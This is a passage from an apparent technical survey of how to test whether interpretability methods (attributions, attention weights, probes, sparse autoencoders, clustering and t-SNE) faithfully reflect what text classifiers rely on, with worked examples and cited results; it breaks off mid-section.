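All these tests would be easier to judge if researchers knew what the model had relied on. Human annotations can't supply this. As Sarpong and Commey point out, methods that do well on tests of the model often miss the words that people mark as evidence, and this could be the fault of the method, the model or neither. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts in the training data, so that they knew the answer in advance. Their protocol has five steps:

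1. Invent tokens that do not occur in the dataset and a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Insert the tokens in copies of real texts, set the labels by the rule, and add the copies to the training data, which grows by 20%.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model follows the rule on new texts and the second does not.
5. See whether each attribution method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

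Bastings and colleagues used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another token is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first, and neither token predicts it alone. For both two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels. Real shortcuts can also depend on a combination of tokens. For example, "3 out of 10" in a review reveals the label, though "3" alone means little.

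The check in step 4 makes this test more convincing than a deletion test. Models trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the planted texts correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average. Grading the explanations also doesn't require deleting anything from the texts, and the planted tokens appeared in the mixed training data.

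Bastings and colleagues ran the protocol on two collections of film reviews and one of toxic comments, with BERT and an LSTM. Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, counting one token for the simplest rule and two for the others. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the nine combinations of dataset and rule:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
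| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients (mask or unknown-word baseline) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

One of the simplest methods, which scores each word by the length of its gradient vector, worked best for BERT. Some researchers had dismissed it because a length is never negative and so cannot show which label a word supports. The methods in the top two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn a vector with hundreds of entries into one number. One takes the vector's length, and the other averages its entries, which lets positive and negative ones cancel.

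The choice of baseline also mattered. For the rule about order on short reviews, integrated gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.71 with the mask token as the baseline and 0.14 with the padding token. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 usually made little difference.

A good result on one model or rule did not carry over to others. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews when the shortcut required two tokens. Gradient length often found only one of the two tokens in the LSTM. A developer can't use this table to choose a method for a different kind of network, but could repeat the protocol on that network with the kind of shortcut they are worried about.

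The results come from a single training run per model, and the shortcuts are unusually clear-cut. Eshuijs and colleagues object that such tests cover only extreme cases. In their experiments, an actor's name affected the classifier even when only 80% of the training reviews containing it had the matching label. Accuracy on reviews with the opposite label still fell by 4 points. How high such a name should rank is harder to determine, because the classifier uses it alongside the rest of the review.

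When a shortcut depends on the order of two tokens, even an attribution with perfect precision explains only part of it. Highlighting both tokens shows the developer where to look, but not that their order matters.

### A theorem about Shapley values and integrated gradients

The evidence against attributions so far has come from particular models, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

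Suppose a user wants to know how the output would respond to changes in one input near its present value, for example whether it would rise or fall. The user sees the attribution and applies any decision rule to it. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of a correct answer when the output rises and when it falls, each for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

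specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an average text or a vector of zeros usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave differently inside and outside that neighbourhood, which is true of most neural networks.

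A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. A complete method must then give the input an attribution of f(1) − f(0). Take two models that are both 0 at x = 1. Between 0.8 and 1.2, one follows x − 1 and the other follows 1 − x. Below 0.8, each continues in a straight line to −0.5 at x = 0. The attribution is 0.5 for both models, although increasing the input slightly raises one output and lowers the other. Changing the value at 0 can produce any other attribution without affecting the behaviour near 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because one can choose a model that depends on only one of them.

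The proof needs inputs that can take more than a few values. The entries of an embedding can, so the theorem covers integrated gradients on BERT. It doesn't directly cover Shapley values for words that are simply present or absent, but the same ambiguity exists there. Compare the toy classifier with one that has no interaction:

z = 0.5g − 2n

Both classifiers give "not good" a logit of −1.5, with Shapley values of +0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not". Deleting "good" raises the logit by 1 in the toy classifier and lowers it by 0.5 in the other. A user who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether deleting "good" will raise or lower the logit.

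A worst-case theorem may not describe the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to decide whether to increase or decrease an input, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the datasets contained text, so the size of the problem for text classifiers is uncertain.

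### What the theorem leaves standing

In a linear model, most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour correctly. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes to an input, which is little help with whole words. A user can also run the model on the altered input and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated runs can detect whether an output is sensitive to an input, provided that there is a limit L on how fast the output can change. If n runs sample changes of up to δ, the probability of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

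1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance for one input. Checking ten inputs together takes about 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%. Direct testing therefore takes far fewer runs for a specific question than for an open-ended search.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, in which attributions to single features fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features instead. The toy classifier is a simple case of this, since a separate score of −3 for the pair "not good" would remove the errors that no scores for the two words alone could avoid.

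Restricting the class of possible models can also make an explanation more informative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might label other inputs. For tabular data, they prove that SHAP values and anchors (rules that preserve a label) are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree's depth is limited. Counterfactual edits are uninformative for arbitrary differentiable functions, but informative if the function's rate of change is limited.

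An edit that changes the label shows how the model behaves on only two inputs, the original text and the edited one, so the result for counterfactuals is less surprising than it may seem. To infer the model's behaviour on a third input, the user has to know something about the model in advance. For example, if we knew that a sentiment classifier had no interactions between words, Shapley values of +0.5 and −2, measured against a logit of 0 for the empty text, would determine its score for all four toy texts.

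### Stating a claim that a test could refute

The attribution of +0.5 for "good" is wrong as a prediction about deleting the word and right as an average over orders, so it is neither faithful nor unfaithful until somebody says which is meant. Here are some claims that people might base on attributions, with tests that could refute them:

| User | Claim | Intervention | Result that would refute the claim |
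|---|---|---|---|
| Writer appealing against moderation | The comment would have passed without "kill" | Replace "kill" with "remove" | The label is still "toxic" |
| Developer looking for shortcuts | Actors' names affect the labels | Swap the names in several hundred reviews | No more labels change than when swapping other names, such as those of characters |
| Lender explaining a refusal | High credit use was a principal reason | Set credit use to the level of an applicant who just qualified | The score hardly moves, whether or not other factors change too |

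Replacing a word with another that fits the sentence produces more natural text than leaving a gap, but the new word adds its own meaning. The classifier may label a sentence harmless with "remove" but not with "destroy", so a claim that it relied on the original word is safer if it holds across several replacements.

Attributions are still useful for deciding what to test. A 200-word review has 200 possible single deletions and 19,900 possible pairs, and few people would want to try them all. On BERT, ranking words by the length of the gradient put planted shortcuts at the top almost every time. A developer could start with the top-ranked words, swap the suspicious ones and rely on how the labels change rather than on the attribution.

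## Does information found inside a model drive its output?

Claims about the inside of a model are harder to test than claims about words, because a property can be readable from an embedding without affecting the label. Suppose one entry of a sentiment classifier's last embedding is 1 for reviews that mention a price and 0 for all others. A probe would detect mentions of a price perfectly, but if the output layer multiplies that entry by 0, the entry has no effect on the label.

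We should expect a model like BERT to contain unused information of this kind, because it learned to fill in all sorts of masked words before fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues distinguish between the information a model encodes and the reasons for its predictions, and they cite evidence that language models encode linguistic features irrelevant to the labels.

### The dispute over attention weights

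Attention weights seem to avoid this problem, since the model uses them to compute its output. In the classifiers that started the dispute, an LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a vector h_t for each word. An attention layer then gives each word a weight α_t. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the logit depends on the weighted average of the vectors:

z = θ · Σ_t α_t h_t

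Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the picture as an explanation. If "waste" had most of the weight in a negative review, readers would conclude that it caused the label.

If attention weights explain a model's output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both predictions in *Attention is not Explanation*.

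The agreement was weak. Jain and Wallace measured it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, all the averages were below 0.15. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, the τ between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. The LSTM's mixing of words therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement.

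Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01. Both changes often left the output nearly the same. For one negative review, the model's original weights were mostly on "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same probability of 0.01 for "positive".

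The toy review "not good" shows how this can happen. Suppose each word's vector contains so much information about the other word that "not" alone would give a logit of −1.45 and "good" alone would give −1.55. Weights of 0.9 on "not" and 0.1 on "good" give −1.46, and swapping the weights gives −1.54. A heatmap of the weights could therefore highlight either word, although the model's output would hardly change.

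In some cases, shuffling the weights did change the output a lot. One was when a classifier decided from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

### What counts as a fair alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but not the test with alternative weights. The trained model would never produce those weights, because Jain and Wallace had disconnected them from the part of the network that computes them. The search for alternative weights also had a lot of freedom, because it could start afresh for every review and had to preserve only one probability while adjusting one weight per token, or 179 weights for an average IMDB review.

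For Wiegreffe and Pinter, a fair alternative is a complete model that computes its own weights for every text. They trained such models to match the original's predictions while moving their attention away from the original's, using the loss

(difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention)

They succeeded, though the weights usually differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. On IMDB, one alternative had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its probabilities differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. But some difference is normal. On the diabetes task, just retraining the ordinary model from another random start changed the attention for negative cases considerably.

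Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether learned attention was necessary. On news articles, a model forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention, so they excluded the news tasks as uninformative. These scores show that the task doesn't need learned attention, but a model that has it may still use it.

Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. These are its F1 scores:

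| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most helpful on three of the four tasks, so they aren't arbitrary. But this result is better evidence about which words are useful for the task than about which words the LSTM relied on.

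The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative explanations should worry anyone who wants attention to give a single faithful account. But they regard attention as one possible explanation among several, whereas Jain and Wallace would want a faithful explanation to cover all the plausible ones.

### Attention since 2019

Transformers complicate the question, because they have many sets of attention weights. GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so it computes 144 for every text. Sarpong and Commey list attention rollout as one of two standard ways to combine them. Rollout averages the heads in each layer into a matrix A, mixes in the identity matrix I to represent what each position keeps of its own vector, and multiplies across layers:

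R = Π_ℓ (A_ℓ + I)/2

Suppose the position of "good" gives 40% of its attention to "not" in each of two layers, while "not" attends only to itself. Each layer then mixes a 20% share of the vector at "not" into the vector at "good". After two layers, the share of "not" in the vector at "good" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that this calculation assumes vectors mix in proportion to the attention weights, and notes that people still widely use these weights for debugging.

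*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the dispute over attention. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken. They isolate the part of the attention matrix that affects the output and report that it provides minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting that output. Their defence covers tasks that depend on context and models in which attention plays an explanatory role, so someone still has to show that a given classifier is such a model.

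Experiments that intervene on the model have been more useful. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, deleted random parts of the input for 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and used the effects to learn how far to trust each head. The score of a token is then

Σ_heads θ_head · (attention from that head to the token)

For new texts, this method predicted the effects of deletions about as well as methods that make many deletions for every text. A plain average over heads did poorly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. Attention weights can be good evidence once somebody has measured which heads matter. The tests covered generated answers and summaries instead of labels, but this probably applies to classifiers too.

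Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a small Llama model, and the effects in a third model roughly cancelled out. They conclude that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. However, they gave every head the same bonus, and individual heads can matter, as they did in the GPT-2 review classifier with the planted actors' names. They also confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

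### Did the probe find the property or learn it?

Probes have a problem of their own, since a probe is also a model and may learn the property from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training each probe a second time on a task that has nothing to do with language. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random one of the 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Good" might always count as a verb. The probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

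selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is no better at the real task than the others, but it can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

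Other researchers dispute the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task doesn't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control. The best model for such a task purely memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe, which prompts the model, scored 74.5% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper argues that embeddings may contribute to the control score even when the labels are random. This seems right, since embeddings that clearly identify words make random tags easier to memorise.

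*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the embeddings, as an alternative to measuring a probe's accuracy. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs a longer code than one that doesn't, even if both are equally accurate.

Researchers still use controls, and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score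 is 1. Similarly, someone probing a review classifier for sarcasm could shuffle the labels among reviews of the same length to check whether the probe relies on length.

However, even a perfectly selective probe would detect the price entry that the model doesn't use. Testing whether the model uses a property requires changing that property inside the model and checking whether the output changes.

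### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions it used. For a single direction w, the new embedding is

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

They then trained another probe on what was left and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Deleting any large part of an embedding will probably do harm, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

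BERT originally predicted about 94% of words correctly (the words were visible in the input, which makes this easy):

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
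| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech matters, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. A probe could identify phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, although they tested only six properties, too few to rule one out.

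The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy returned to at least 92% for the other properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the procedure must have removed other information as well.

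Even when the result is clear, the method tests only whether the property matters after the layer where it is removed, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so later nonlinear layers might recover the rest.

### Null tests for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make it easy to find features that look meaningful, so researchers need to know how often such features also appear in models that have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) checked this using models with random weights. The usual automatic scores did not distinguish SAEs for these models from SAEs for trained ones.

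Even a random network gives "good" and "terrible" different starting vectors, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to "good", and a language model can describe it accurately. An accurate description is therefore evidence that the feature tracks something in the text, but not that the model learned it or uses it. The filter in the detector of AI-written text, which kept features with accurate descriptions, would be open to the same objection on its own, but the detector's developers also measured the effect of removing features.

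Another test is to train the SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. SAEs with the TopK rule, which ClassifSAE and SAEfarer both use, varied more than those with the older sparsity penalty. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that SAEs can function alike without having reproducible features.

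One SAE training run might produce separate features for praise and for acting, while another might produce a single feature for praise of the acting. Both could describe the embeddings well, so a developer who attributes an error to one feature should at least check whether a second SAE leads to the same diagnosis.

When there are thousands of features to search, some will also appear related to sentiment by chance. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would pick out about 26 of 512 features even if none had anything to do with sentiment. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences and the 512 most active of 32,768 sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, a small language model.

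Each feature gets a knockoff, an artificial copy with the same pattern of correlations but no information of its own about the label. A logistic regression then predicts the sentiment from all 1,024 columns, and each feature's score is

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with scores below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have scores above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

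(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 can have scored below −0.158, because 12 would give (12 + 1)/129, which is just over the limit of 0.1. On average, no more than about 10% of the features selected this way should be false discoveries.

That guarantee depends on a good model of how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, although a typical SAE feature is zero in most texts. Enkhbayar also overstates the result by describing the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlation. A feature for film titles may be real but unrelated to sentiment, and if two features carry the same information, the regression may give all the weight to one of them.

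The test's main limitation for explaining a classifier is that it used the dataset's labels, and Pythia was not classifying anything. Using the labels a classifier assigns would show which features are associated with its decisions but, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, not which features cause them.

### What ablation can miss

Ablation does test causes, but a part can matter even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose that, for texts containing "good", a classifier computes

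z = 2 − 3.5(u + v)

where u is 1 if the text contains "not", and v is a backup that switches on only if u has failed to register the "not". In "not good", u is 1, v is 0 and the logit is −1.5. If we set u to 0, v becomes 1 and the logit stays at −1.5. We might conclude that u has no effect, although it did all the work in the intact model. The remedy is to hold v at its normal value of 0 while removing u, which raises the logit to 2. In a large network, the difficulty is knowing which parts to hold.

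The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a unit has the value 5 in every text, and the output layer has learned to subtract that 5. The unit carries no information about the text, but setting it to 0 lowers every logit by 5, so the logit for "good" falls from 2 to −3. This happens because the ablation puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Replacing the unit's value with its average, which is 5, correctly changes nothing. But an average can also be a value that never occurs, such as 5 for a unit that is 4 in negative reviews and 6 in positive ones. Activation patching avoids this problem, but the patched value and the values of the other units may still form a combination that no text produces.

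This generalizes Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached attention weights. It applies more to LACOAT, which changed predictions by subtracting the centre of a whole cluster, than to ClassifSAE's causal tests, where a sparse feature is often zero anyway.

### A test that could settle the question

Suppose a researcher believes that a review classifier uses a certain feature to recognize negated opinions. The researcher should choose the feature using one set of reviews, write down predictions for another set, and test those predictions in three ways.

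The first is to remove the feature. "Not good" should then become positive and "not bad" should become negative, while "good" and "bad" keep their labels. Predicting changes in both directions matters because removing a feature that simply meant "negative review" would push every review towards "positive".

The second intervention is to add the feature. Adding it to "good" should make the label negative, and adding it to "bad" should make the label positive. The researcher has to add it early enough in the network for later layers to combine it with the adjective. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) similarly went beyond amnesic probing by changing the information that embeddings encode instead of only removing it.

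The third is to repeat both with random features of equal size, meaning features that change the embedding by the same amount, which should produce neither result. As in the LACOAT experiments, random directions are too easy a comparison, because each accounts for only 1/768 of a BERT embedding's squared length on average. Other features from the same SAE are a better choice if they are active about as often and removing them changes the embedding about as much. If removing the negation feature changes 60 of 100 predicted labels and removing the matched features changes about three, negation is a good explanation. If removing the matched features changes 50, the intervention is mostly damaging the embedding.

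If adding a feature changes the output but removing it doesn't, the model probably has another route for the same information. If removing it changes the output but adding it doesn't, the feature may be necessary but take effect only when other features are present.

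## Do clusters reflect the model or the clustering method?

K-means and Ward's method return K clusters whether or not the embeddings form any groups, so they cannot fail in an informative way, as a probe for negation can.

Suppose a sentiment classifier places 1,000 reviews evenly along a line, with no gaps, from 0 for the most scathing to 1 for the most glowing. With K = 2, k-means cuts the line at 0.5, and anyone who reads the clusters will call them "negative" and "positive". With K = 3, it cuts the line into thirds, and the middle third looks like a distinct group of mixed reviews. In both cases, two neighbouring reviews on either side of a cut are as alike as any other two neighbours.

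K-means can also miss a real gap. It looks for the K centres that minimise the total squared distance from each embedding to its centre. Suppose 1,000 reviews lie evenly between 0 and 10, another ten sit together at 14, and K is 2. Separating the ten from the rest gives a total of about 8,300, while cutting the large group in half and adding the ten to the upper half gives about 2,500. K-means therefore splits the large group instead of separating the ten. *An Aposteriorical Clusterability Criterion for k-Means++ and Simplicity of Clustering* (2017) notes that k-means can overlook a clear separation and that its result does not show whether the data were suited to clustering.

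### Scores for a set of clusters

Researchers often judge clusters by their silhouette score. For one text it is

S = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means almost no separation. In the example with two clusters on a line, a review at 0.25 is on average 0.125 from its own cluster and 0.5 from the other, so it scores 0.75. The average over the whole line is 0.63. That would look like good evidence for two clusters to someone who had not seen the line, so a silhouette score needs comparing with the score for similar data without groups.

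Other measures compare the clusters with known labels. Purity is the share of texts that have the most common label in their cluster. If 55% of texts are positive, purity cannot fall below 0.55, and it reaches 1 when every text is its own cluster. Durrani and colleagues warn that very small clusters can produce scores that are "high but wrong". A cluster containing only "bad" and "worse" matches the category of adjectives perfectly, so a model with hundreds of such clusters would seem to have learned grammar very well.

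A third kind of measure is how closely repeated runs agree. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of items that two runs both group together or both separate, and adjusts the count so that random clusters score about 0 and identical ones score 1. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) reports this index for five runs of k-means on GPT-2's token embeddings. Agreement fell as the number of clusters (K) rose but stayed far above 0.

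Clusters can be stable without being well separated, though. Every run of k-means would cut the evenly filled line in nearly the same place. In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) embedded exam questions according to which language models answered them correctly, then sorted the questions into between 37 and 87 clusters. The results hardly varied over ten random starts, but the silhouette scores were low for every number of clusters they tried. They conclude that the embeddings do not divide into sharply separated groups.

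### Distance, layer, sample and K

The choice of distance measure can affect which words are grouped together. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 1), "excellent" (4, 4) and "terrible" (1, −1). "Good" is closer to "terrible" (2.0) than to "excellent" (4.2) in Euclidean distance. But the cosine distance between "good" and "excellent" is zero, because it compares only directions. Neither measure is wrong, but a researcher who reports that the model groups "good" with "terrible" should say which measure they used.

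The contents of a cluster depend on both the layer and the sample. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, ran 10,000 occurrences of nouns from Wikipedia through Qwen3-8B. In the early and middle layers, an occurrence's nearest neighbours were almost all other occurrences of the same noun. In the final layer, that share fell to between 20% and 40% for the samples with the most varied vocabulary. Clusters from an early layer may therefore only group occurrences by word. A researcher can prevent this by limiting how often each word occurs, as Dalvi and colleagues did with BERT, but the limit then partly determines what the clusters contain. If no word occurs more than ten times, every cluster of 11 or more occurrences must include different words.

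Osman and colleagues also show that the choice of sample can reverse a comparison. They estimated how many dimensions nouns and prepositions effectively occupy. Nouns occupied more in ordinary text, which had over 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions, but prepositions occupied more when both classes had 25 words with 400 occurrences each. A comparison between the clusters of positive and negative reviews could be reversed in the same way if people complain in more varied words than they praise.

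There is no agreed way to choose K, the number of clusters. Durrani and colleagues tried two standard methods on their classifiers. One was to take the K with the best silhouette score, which gave 10, far too few in their view. The other was to take the K beyond which extra clusters stop improving the fit, which produced many clusters of fewer than five words. They settled on 600 after trying a range of values, and accept that it may not be the best choice. Their findings were similar with 1,000 clusters, which suggests that the results don't depend much on the exact K.

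### How many positive clusters come from chance

The 95% rule of Durrani and colleagues covers only clusters with more than five different words, so the smallest cluster that can count as positive has six members, all of which must come from positive texts. If 55% of all tokens do, the probability for six random tokens is

0.55⁶ = 0.028

With 600 such clusters, we should expect about 17 "positive" ones from a model that has learned nothing about sentiment, and about five "negative" ones. In a cluster of 20, at least 19 members must come from positive texts, and the probability is much smaller:

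20 × 0.55¹⁹ × 0.45 + 0.55²⁰ = 0.0001

If the tokens are independent, chance is therefore a serious problem for small clusters but negligible for large ones. Tokens often aren't independent, because all the tokens in a review share its label. If the 20 tokens come from five reviews, four from each, the cluster passes whenever all five reviews are positive, which has a probability of 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

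| Random cluster | Probability of counting as positive | Expected number among 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens from 6 texts | 0.028 | 17 |
| 20 tokens from 20 texts | 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| 20 tokens from 5 texts | 0.05 | 30 |

Self-attention mixes information between the tokens of a text, which makes their embeddings more alike. A cluster can therefore easily contain tokens from only a few texts, so anyone who reports positive clusters should also report how many texts each one includes tokens from.

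These numbers do not overturn the findings of Durrani and colleagues, because the same procedure found only neutral clusters in the models before fine-tuning. If chance produced many positive clusters, some should have appeared there too. The comparison isn't perfect, because fine-tuning may change cluster sizes or make tokens from the same text more alike.

### What flat pictures add and leave out

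People usually look at clusters in a picture, which means reducing hundreds of dimensions to two. A popular method for this is t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours together. For each point i, it turns the distances d to the other points into shares:

share of j = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where σ_i sets the size of the neighbourhood. It then arranges the points on a page so that their shares there, from a similar formula, are as close as possible to the originals.

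Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a picture with perfectly separate clusters can come from data with almost no separation. This is because adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, so the shares do not change. Suppose texts in the same cluster are 1 apart and texts in different clusters are 3 apart. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. If we add 100 to every squared distance, the distances become 10.05 and 10.44 and the score falls to 0.04, but t-SNE can draw the same picture.

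Like t-SNE, k-means and Ward's method favour the same clusters after a constant C is added to every squared distance. Ward's method merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the within-cluster sum of squares. The constant adds C/2 to that increase for every possible merge, so the merges happen in the same order. In k-means, it adds the same amount to the total within-cluster sum of squares for every way of dividing the texts into K groups, so the best division stays the same. A t-SNE picture that agrees with the clusters is therefore not independent evidence that they are far apart.

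Earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays clusters that are well separated in the original data, so its plots are still useful for finding candidate clusters. But t-SNE can also hide clusters. In one experiment by Bergam and colleagues, it correctly showed two groups, but no longer did after they added a single point at the centre of the data.

### A claim of two clusters, re-examined

A re-analysis from September 2026 shows how several of these problems can combine. It concerns text that language models generated, not a text classifier, but the methods are the same. It revisits a 2025 study in which Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They embedded the answers, plotted them in two dimensions and reported only two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

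*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. The picture came from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most. In the new data, the two directions shown accounted for only 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model. In the original researchers' shared responses from 43 models, the figure was 18% to 19%. A flat view can merge groups that differ in the dimensions it drops, just as eight clusters at the corners of a cube look like four from directly above.

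Schaeffer and colleagues then applied three clustering methods to embeddings with 128 dimensions:

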